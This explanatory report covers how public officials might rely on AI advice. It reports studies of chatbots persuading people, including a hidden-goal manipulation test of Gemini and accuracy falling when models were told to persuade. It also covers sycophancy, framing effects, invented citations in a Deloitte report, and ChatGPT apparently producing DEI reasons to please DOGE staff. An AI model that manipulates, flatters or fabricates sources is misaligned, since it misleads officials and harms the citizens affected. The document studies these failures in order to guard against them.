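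A model with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. If a chatbot gives 35% as its best estimate of the risk and the ministry publishes it, depositors will withdraw their money. News reports about the run may then enter the text on which developers train the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which predictions change their environment and the environment supplies the data for retraining. Besides asking the supplier how it trained the model, the ministry therefore has to consider who will see the forecast and what they are likely to do.

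### How well chatbots persuade people

An answer can also change events by changing the mind of the official or voter who reads it. Several large experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how well chatbots persuade people when instructed to.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these persuasion experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. In each conversation, the model was told to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the versions tested moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36%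 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Models were most persuasive when they offered facts, or what looked like facts. Models instructed to provide information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model personal details about the participant added less than half a point. But the instruction to provide information also made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. Using it made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so building a persuasive system doesn't require the resources of a leading laboratory.

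In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in the United States. In an experiment with 12,988 people, conversations with four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. Telling the models to provide information didn't make them more persuasive overall, and it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the instruction may not help with every model.

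In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but the AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, the AI's lead was 4.1 points.

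The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write replies of about 50 words at the debaters' speed. This partly supports the idea behind the low-bandwidth oracle. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims in each conversation, down from about 37. But it was still as persuasive as the best-prepared debaters, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of short replies from that of slow ones. A department that capped the length of its chatbot's answers might reduce the chatbot's influence but shouldn't expect to remove it.

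Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so if a minister consults an AI adviser every day or if someone signs a decision the same afternoon.

Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people, in which a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause, but changed opinions mainly among those who didn't. A test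 that measures only whether a chatbot changes officials' opinions could therefore miss its effect on what they do.

Telling a model to be honest may not make it less persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations with participants in the UK, the US and India. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and another not to deceive or invent anything. In conversations about public policy, the first version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both versions changed beliefs more than slanted information cards did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. In conversations about health, however, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a belief people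 already held, so a ministry can't assume that a test in one field applies to another.

These experiments show what models can do when told to persuade, but an ordinary request for advice contains no such instruction. The participants were mostly paid volunteers, and none of the experiments tested officials deciding real cases. Still, a supplier could secretly instruct a model to persuade, and the reader may not notice. In the contest with the debaters, whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. An official who feels well informed after talking to a chatbot should still check its claims against another source.

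### Scientist AI

Some researchers would rather build a system with no goal of persuading or pleasing anyone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so if several theories fitted the evidence, the answer would reflect all of them. If asked about the bank, the system would give a probability of a run that took account of competing explanations.

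Another proposed use of the Scientist AI is to guard other systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The paper sets out a research plan, and the leading chatbots on sale in late 2026 are a different kind of system. A ministry can ask an ordinary chatbot for probabilities and competing explanations, but that chatbot was trained partly to give answers that human raters liked.

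In the bank run example, even a perfect Scientist AI couldn't determine from the evidence alone whether to report 5% or 98%, because either answer would be correct once published. Its designers would have to specify whether the question assumes that people will read the answer. If they specify that nobody will, the AI will give the counterfactual oracle's answer, which can still start a run when depositors are nervous.

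Another objection is that other software could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, as it can a chatbot, by repeatedly querying it for the action that would best achieve a goal and carrying out that action. A department that bought a Scientist AI would still have to control how other software used its answers.

There is also a commercial objection, which the writer Gwern Branwen made about similar proposals in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will be more useful than systems that only answer questions, and will also give better answers, because they can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run. If he is right, companies will keep building agents. That matters less to a ministry that only wants a forecast, since it loses little by buying a system that can't act, if someone will sell it one.

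## Testing the answers before relying on them

A ministry that buys a system that only gives advice still has to know whether the answers are good enough to base a decision on. Bad answers are often hard to tell from good ones because a language model writes both fluently. South Koreans saw this in October 2026, when their president and his opponents asked the same chatbot about much the same issue and published conflicting answers.

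### The Gemini dispute

South Korea abolished its old prosecution office on 2 October 2026 and set up two agencies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of both to attend Cabinet meetings, and Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the investigation agency, attended on 20 October. Such officials had customarily stayed away because they may have to investigate the president or his ministers. According to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Chosun Ilbo newspaper report, no prosecutor general had attended in the 25 years from 2000, and police chiefs had attended only three times.

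The next day Lee posted an answer on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". It called the objection to the chiefs' attendance unconstitutional, and sophistry that denied the president's authority over the executive. According to NewsTomato's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026), the post relied on three provisions. Article 66(4) of the constitution places executive power in a government headed by the president. Article 11 of the Government Organization Act gives him authority to supervise government agencies. Article 12(4) of the same act lets the heads of important central agencies attend Cabinet meetings and speak about their own work, if the prime minister designates them.

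Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini, and Yi collected the answers. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and was told that it could make them look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. A third member of the party, Na Kyung-won, shared an answer about the threat to investigators' neutrality and accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader asked about Lee's own criminal trials, which have been on hold since he took office, and reported that Gemini's answer was that they should of course resume.

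On 22 October, Sung Ki-hong, Lee's senior secretary for public relations, replied that the president had only checked facts about laws and had not asked an AI how to govern. Sung also pointed out that Lee had made the same argument at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October, eight days before the post (박, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*, 2026). Lee said he had already known the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were contradicting basic logic and facts.

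That is a fair reply to the charge that a chatbot was running the country, because Lee had made up his mind before he posted its answer. But when someone publishes a chatbot's agreement with a view they already hold, readers learn very little about whether the view is right.

### Looking up a rule and asking for a verdict

The office's description fits part of the post. Anyone can read Article 12(4) of the act to check who may attend a Cabinet meeting. Whether the prime minister has designated the two chiefs is a matter of record. A model that finds the right article in seconds saves an official some work, and if it finds the wrong one, she will notice when she reads it.

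"Unconstitutional" and "sophistry" are judgments. Article 12(4) allows certain chiefs to attend, but it doesn't establish whether inviting them is wise or whether people who worry about neutrality are denying the constitution. The opposition's questions were mostly about neutrality. It can be lawful but unwise for an investigator to sit in the Cabinet, so several of the "opposite" answers could be true together.

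One answer did address the rule. 观察者网 reports that when the Chosun Ilbo asked Gemini whether the arrangement was right, Gemini replied that such chiefs are in principle not among those who attend. Readers could check that claim, unlike "sophistry", against the act and the Cabinet's own regulations.

In *Stop saying these things about AI* (Lim, 2026), the columnist Lim Woong objected that Korea already has ministries that interpret statutes and plenty of constitutional scholars, and that an answer can be plausible without being justified. He did think chatbots were useful for finding the relevant clauses.

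An official can tell the two kinds of question apart by asking what would show that an answer is wrong. In Maria Lund's housing benefit claim, the official can check the file for how many weeks late she applied, and the law for whether the council can pay for those weeks. Whether her hospital stay was a good reason for all eight weeks is a verdict, which can be checked only against someone else's judgement. Four faults in language models affect answers of this second kind most, though one of them, invention, also makes simple look-ups unreliable.

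### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. It comes partly from training on human ratings, which can reward a model for pleasing the rater. The model can infer what a user thinks only from what the user has typed.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 factual questions with known answers to 14 models and added a correct or incorrect opinion from the user, phrased in 21 ways. Every model was susceptible to these opinions. Larger models resisted incorrect opinions better but were no better at recovering from their own mistakes. The strongest influences were how confidently the user stated the opinion, whom the user attributed it to, and whether the user presented it as a view that the model shared. The user's expertise or authority made little difference. Leaving her own view out of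 a question therefore helps an official more than hiding her job title.

Sycophancy is harder to deal with on questions of opinion than on questions of fact. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, open debates and comparisons of which answer is better. Its score is positive when a model agrees with a position more after a nudge towards it than after a nudge away from it. On moral judgements, the average ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral. On comparisons of answers, which leave more room for opinion, it ranged from 0.25 to 1.35. On contested questions, however, some strongly worded nudges pushed Claude Haiku the other way. An office therefore can't correct for sycophancy by assuming that every answer leans towards the user by the same amount.

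### Dependence on wording

A question can steer a model even when the person asking has no opinion. The model continues the whole text it receives, so a premise in the question becomes part of what it reasons from. "Did the claimant's hospital stay cause the delay?" and "Did the claimant's disorganisation cause the delay?" are about the same eight-week delay, but each gives the model a different explanation to consider.

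*FramingQA* (2026) tests whether models in law, medicine, finance and robotics give consistent answers about the same fact when the question changes. The evidence stays fixed, and each question names either the correct answer or a wrong one. The models' answers were inconsistent. *FramingQA* distinguishes this from sycophancy because no user expresses a view or applies pressure. The model reasons from a false premise in the question.

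Such results are easy to overstate, because two paraphrases may differ slightly in meaning, and then different answers are not a fault. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) addresses this by using a proposal and its negation. If a model agrees that the council should pay for the late weeks, it ought to disagree that the council should not pay for them. Agreeing with both is incoherent, and an auditor can see this without expertise in benefits law.

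Chatbots can also give different responses to identical questions, as the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler warned in August (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). The software usually picks each token partly at random, and an early difference can change the rest of the answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) accounts for this in its test of high-stakes advice. It describes one risk as a chance of gain or as the equivalent chance of loss, then compares the difference in advice with the ordinary variation between repeated runs. Without that comparison, an office could mistake random variation for an effect of its wording.

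### Invented facts and sources

A model produces a reference in the same way as any other text, one likely token after another. If a law or a well-known book appeared many times in its training text, the reference will probably be right. If not, the model can still produce something that looks like a reference, with a plausible author, title and year. A search tool reduces the problem by putting real documents into the model's input. But Bryson warns that there is no reason to believe a chatbot's answer came from the source it reports, so a real reference may not support the claim beside it.

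In 2025, Australia's government published a report that contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment and references to research that didn't exist, the Associated Press reported that October. The employment department had paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 for the 237-page report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because one reference credited a professor at his university with a book she had never written, and he found up to 20 errors. Deloitte agreed to repay part of the fee, and a corrected version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model supplied through Microsoft's Azure service.

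The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the department had published the first version without noticing the errors, and they were discovered because a reader happened to know the professor's field. A false reference to an obscure engineering report might have gone unnoticed for years.

Made-up details can also be hard to spot in otherwise competent work. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models descriptions of the legal changes in 15 Romanian bills. They told each model to write the most likely official memorandum explaining each bill's purpose, five times per bill, which produced 450 texts. Another language model then compared these with the actual memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5.

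Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Claude Haiku had the widest gap between covering the right arguments (4.45) and getting specific facts right (4.09). It tended to support the right kinds of argument with fabricated article numbers, wrong dates or invented references to institutions. A busy legislator who recognised the arguments might well not check the article numbers.

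Models did best on procedural amendments and on bills that put EU directives into national law, averaging 4.53. They did worst on bills with particular political origins, such as one that set aside money for a single religious institution (3.93). For these bills, they produced reasonable-sounding motives from general templates, without information about why the bills were proposed.

These marks call for some caution. The judging model never gave a mark below 3, and it tended to give longer texts higher marks, which favoured the top three. The memoranda were on public websites, so some may have been in the models' training text. A memorandum also presents the case for a bill, so a model that reproduces it well has guessed the sponsor's reasons, which may not help a legislator judge whether the bill is any good.

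### Political slant

A model's answers can lean towards one side of politics because its training text does, or because the people who rated its outputs or wrote the rating instructions did. A user can't inspect any of these. Lucau and Voicu review the evidence, most of which comes from questionnaires. In 2024 David Rozado gave 24 models eleven tests of political orientation, and most of the models came out left of centre. In 2025 the software company Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to leading models, and all of them came out left of centre. In the same year, Yuksel and colleagues found that the lean shifted significantly with the language of the question, so a Korean ministry can't rely on test results obtained in English.

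Lucau and Voicu argue that a model's ignorance of the local situation is a greater danger to a legislator than a stable slant. Their results support the point about ignorance. But they measured how closely the models matched official reasoning and didn't measure slant in the texts, so their experiment can't show that slant is a small problem.

A model's slant might affect which option comes first in a briefing, or how much evidence the model requires before recommending a cut rather than an increase. A questionnaire doesn't show these effects on advice either, but an office can test for them by giving the model the same proposal under the names of different parties, or by asking it to assess an increase and a cut of equal size and comparing its objections to each.

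### A test on real casework

Many files that public officials handle have no official memorandum to compare an answer with. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system longer than expected. Each family has a service plan with activities such as attending counselling, and caseworkers record every contact in a note. The researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1, to summarise each note and answer yes or no to whether it showed work on a planned activity. They ran the model on their own machines to protect the families' data.

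The sample held 6,031 notes from 100 cases. One researcher labelled every note by hand and took the ambiguous ones to two colleagues at the agency. The table compares her labels with the model's. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of notes without relevant work that the model marked as showing it.

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | False positives |
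|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% |

The last column shows why 73% agreement is worse than it sounds. In the third group, the model reported relevant work in nearly half of the notes that had none, so a manager using it could think a stalled case was moving. The share was 38% in the longest cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. In both groups, new problems had often made the family's plan out of date, and the model tended to count work on those problems as work on the plan.

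Some errors came from missing knowledge. For example, the model didn't connect a hospital's acronym and a mention of "Form 1" with mental health treatment. Others arose because the researchers had removed names as a precaution, which often left the model unable to tell which parent a note was about. A larger model with better instructions would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

It would help less with the disagreements among the professionals. One plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator. They didn't, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The agency's staff could see reasons for and against counting this as progress on the plan, depending partly on whether they took a manager's view or a caseworker's. A single accuracy figure hides such cases, because someone has to choose a "correct" label for each one before calculating the figure.

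### Where models give very good advice

The Romanian and Canadian studies used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026, and the best systems now match or beat experts on questions with definite answers. The evidence above therefore doesn't show that model advice is generally poor.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), by Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra and colleagues (2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that might take a leading expert a day. The model got 49 right. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes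 were in the human solutions.

In both fields somebody can eventually establish the right answer, so developers can also use it in training. Government has many questions like this, such as how many claims will arrive next month, or whether a formula gives the right amount for a tenant with irregular earnings. A council that refused to use a good model for these would give up better answers for no clear gain. But a high score on them is weak evidence that the same model can judge Lund's reason for applying late.

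### A procedure for testing a model

An office can do most of the testing itself with a spreadsheet and some old files. *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an ETHOS article that the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman wrote for Singapore's Civil Service College, recommends starting from the agency's own questions, because a model can do well on one agency's documents and badly on similar-looking ones from another.

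1. Collect past cases whose answers the office knows, perhaps because a tribunal or a senior reviewer settled them. Include awkward ones. The Romanian models would have looked much better on a test made only of EU directives. Leave the outcome out of the file, and avoid published cases that the model may have seen in training.
2. Ask each question neutrally, then in two opposed wordings, one suggesting each answer. Keep the facts identical.
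3. Repeat each wording several times, in a new conversation with any memory feature turned off. Otherwise earlier answers may influence later ones.
4. Put the same questions to several models. Bryson does this for hard questions and prefers models from different countries. Disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement proves less, because models trained on similar text can share a mistake.
5. Open every source. Someone has to confirm that it exists, that it supports the claim, and that a cited law is still in force.
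6. Compare the answers with the known outcomes, and count each kind of error separately. Wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one have different victims. Where the model disagrees with the record, look at the record again too, as the physicists had to.

ETHOS adds that failing such a test is a good reason for concern, but passing it can't guarantee good answers later, because nobody can anticipate every document and purpose that officials will bring to the model. Officials therefore also need to check answers as they use them. With summaries, the main danger is what gets left out. In the article's example, a caseworker misjudges how much time and money someone has because the summary didn't mention a seriously ill relative. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest software that groups the omitted material and displays it so that officials can look through it quickly. Such a display would have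 shown the caseworker the hospital letter in Lund's file.

### Twenty questions asked twice

Suppose the council tests a model on 20 old claims for late weeks. It gives the model the same file for each claim in two separate conversations. In one it asks, "Should the council accept that this claimant had a good reason?" and in the other, "Should the council refuse this claim because the claimant had no good reason?" In 14 cases the two answers lead to the same verdict. In the other 6 the verdict changes with the wording, so the reversal rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

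The council can use these reversals to calculate an upper limit on accuracy before it looks up any outcomes. In each reversed case, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Even if all 14 stable verdicts are right, at most 28 + 6 = 34 of the 40 answers can be correct, which is 85%. In general, with a reversal rate of *r*, average accuracy over the two wordings can't exceed 1 − *r*/2.

The stable verdicts may still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake twice. Suppose 11 of the 14 match the reviewers' decisions. The model was then both stable and correct in 11 of the 20 cases, or 55%. A supplier who quoted only the 11 out of 14 would be leaving out the six harder cases, where the verdict was not stable.

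Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of the reversal rate. If they were a random sample of the council's late claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. That is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to choose between two models that scored 25% and 30%.

The council should next find out whether the wording or chance caused the reversals. It can ask the first question twice in identical words. If only one verdict in 20 changes, the wording probably caused most of the six reversals. If five or six change, the model is unstable on these cases, and taking the majority of several runs might help. A majority won't help much if the wording is the cause, because every run would lean the same way. The direction of the reversals is also evidence, because by chance alone each would be as likely to go against the wording as with it, and all six would go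 with it only once in 64 times.

Framing affects human decisions too, as psychologists found long before anyone tested language models for it. For a fair comparison, the council could give its caseworkers the same 20 files, half in each wording, before deciding that the model is worse. But a slanted question in a single template would bias the answers on every claim in the borough in the same direction, whereas caseworkers' biases differ.

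A reversal rate of 30% is too high for an official to rely on this model's verdict about whether a claimant had a good reason, and she should certainly not quote it to the claimant to support a refusal. She can still use the model to find the regulation, work out the dates and set out the best case for each side, provided she checks the sources and reads the file. The result applies only to this model and this kind of question, so someone should run the 20 questions again if the supplier changes the model or the council rewrites the model's instructions.

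## Who decides when an official signs what the model wrote

A caseworker can safely use a model's recommendation only if she still reads the file, and her office can't easily tell when she has stopped. Suppose Maria Lund's council buys a tool that recommends an outcome for each late claim. In January, caseworkers spend about 12 minutes on a file before they click "approve". By September they spend 40 seconds, because they have come to trust the recommendations and the queue is longer.

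The model has moved from an advisory role to a decision-making one, even though the council has the same procedures and software and the same people sign the letters. Forty seconds is hardly enough time to find the hospital letter in Lund's file, let alone to judge whether it excuses the eighth week.

### How DOGE cancelled 1,400 humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, writers, museums and libraries. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to establish how this happened.

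By law, the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) awards its grants, with advice from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Early in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or judged a humanities project before. Under the president's orders, DOGE's role was to advise agency heads.

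Fox took the grants that staff had marked "not applicable" and submitted the short description of each to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No". He didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the grant applications. These are some of the projects for which ChatGPT answered yes:

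| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's new pavilion for a whale skeleton | It would "create an inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |

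Other answers were closer to what Fox was looking for. ChatGPT also answered yes for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, because the film would amplify "marginalized voices". Fox testified that he agreed.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, without telling him where the reasons came from. On 1 April, McDonald replied that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from email addresses outside the agency.

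Spending half an hour reading each grant's paperwork would have taken 700 hours, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work for two people. Fox and Cavanaugh received the staff's spreadsheet on 13 March, and the first notices are dated 1 April.

### Why the court held the government responsible

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and had then adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant for which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the classifications were the government's own, and that the cancellations were unlawful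 for three reasons:

- They violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The grants supported the recipients' own expression, so the government couldn't withdraw them because it disliked the views expressed or associated the grants with the previous administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had selected grants by characteristics such as race, sex and religion.
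- DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants. McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf".

The third reason would apply even if nobody had used ChatGPT. An agency that tested a model thoroughly and checked every answer could still lose in court because the wrong people made the decision.

The official record had shown almost none of this. In July 2025, before the government had disclosed how DOGE worked, McMahon found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The government later produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. None of them explained how the grants had been selected or mentioned ChatGPT. The government handed over about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered a fuller search. An auditor who looked only at the letters would have found the right official's name on them.

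Using a chatbot left unusually clear evidence once the plaintiffs had access to the files, because Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers were both in a spreadsheet. Jordan Ascher (2026) points out in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that courts very rarely see a discriminatory motive written down so plainly. Offices that want auditors to check their decisions should keep such records on purpose.

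The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the appeals court is still considering the case. McMahon's order requires the government to rescind the cancellations and forbids it to give the money to anyone else.

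### Did ChatGPT decide?

Ascher concludes that DOGE "rubber-stamped" ChatGPT's outputs. This seems right for the yes answers on grants that staff had marked "not applicable". But there is also evidence that ChatGPT made less difference than the story suggests.

McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be "a clean slate". DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon found that 1,057 grants ended because DOGE considered them related to DEI, based on both staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers. Roughly 400 others lost their funding without that finding, so a "No" from ChatGPT can't have given a grant much protection. Fox and Cavanaugh may have wanted to cancel nearly everything and used ChatGPT to supply reasons. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had produced reasons to satisfy its user, which would be sycophancy.

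An auditor can investigate who is deciding by looking separately at what officials do after a "Yes" and after a "No". If they never overrule a "Yes", either the model is deciding those cases or the officials wanted a yes anyway. If they also go ahead after a "No", they had probably decided before they asked. Better review could help an office that trusts its model too much, but it would do little for one that uses a model to justify what it has already decided.

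### Automation bias and selective adherence

Fox had no wish to find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. Most officials want to get their cases right, and researchers have tested whether they still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction about the teachers' performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants also received information that gave them grounds to doubt the prediction.

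In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants also showed what the researchers call selective adherence. They were more likely to follow a prediction from either source when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly using a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, they could become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

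These results compare deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so an official who deferred completely to both would show no automation bias in this design. The results therefore don't show that officials check algorithms properly, though they are sometimes taken to. Selective adherence could also do a lot of damage even if officials overrule the model fairly often. If Lund's caseworker overrules harsh recommendations for people who remind him of his neighbours and accepts them for everyone else, the council's average overturn rate may still look healthy.

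The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested whether reviewers correct a biased system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), it asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer sees one applicant at a time, and discrimination may show up only when someone compares many decisions.

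A language model's fluency may make its errors harder to notice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

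The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small. A doctor who knows the medicine may also be better at spotting an error than a caseworker with an unfamiliar regulation, or worse because she has less time. The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to protect people from a model's mistakes, but it can't show whether training helps, because every doctor had been trained.

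### When officials overrule good advice

Officials can also make decisions worse by intervening. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied US judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended an outcome in each case, and the judges could override it.

These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore compared judges with different habits who received similar cases. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. They made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

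This suggests that some people can add a lot to an algorithm, but an organisation can't assume it employs them. It also gives officials who rarely overrule a tool a reasonable defence. If most overrides are mistakes, a caseworker who accepts nearly every recommendation may make better decisions than a colleague who trusts her instincts.

Judges could object that predicting misconduct isn't their whole job. A judge might release a defendant because she is the only person looking after three children, and a study of predictive accuracy would count that as a poor decision if she then missed a hearing. Results also differ from place to place, so an office has to measure overrides on its own cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment for some defendants and not for others. The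 recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something, such as a text, showed more promise. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI alone, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

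Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but trials with language models have found something similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors with access to GPT-4 evidently didn't use the better answers available from it.

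A second trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), was more encouraging. It tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions. Those who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't and spent about two minutes longer on each case, but they did no better than GPT-4 alone.

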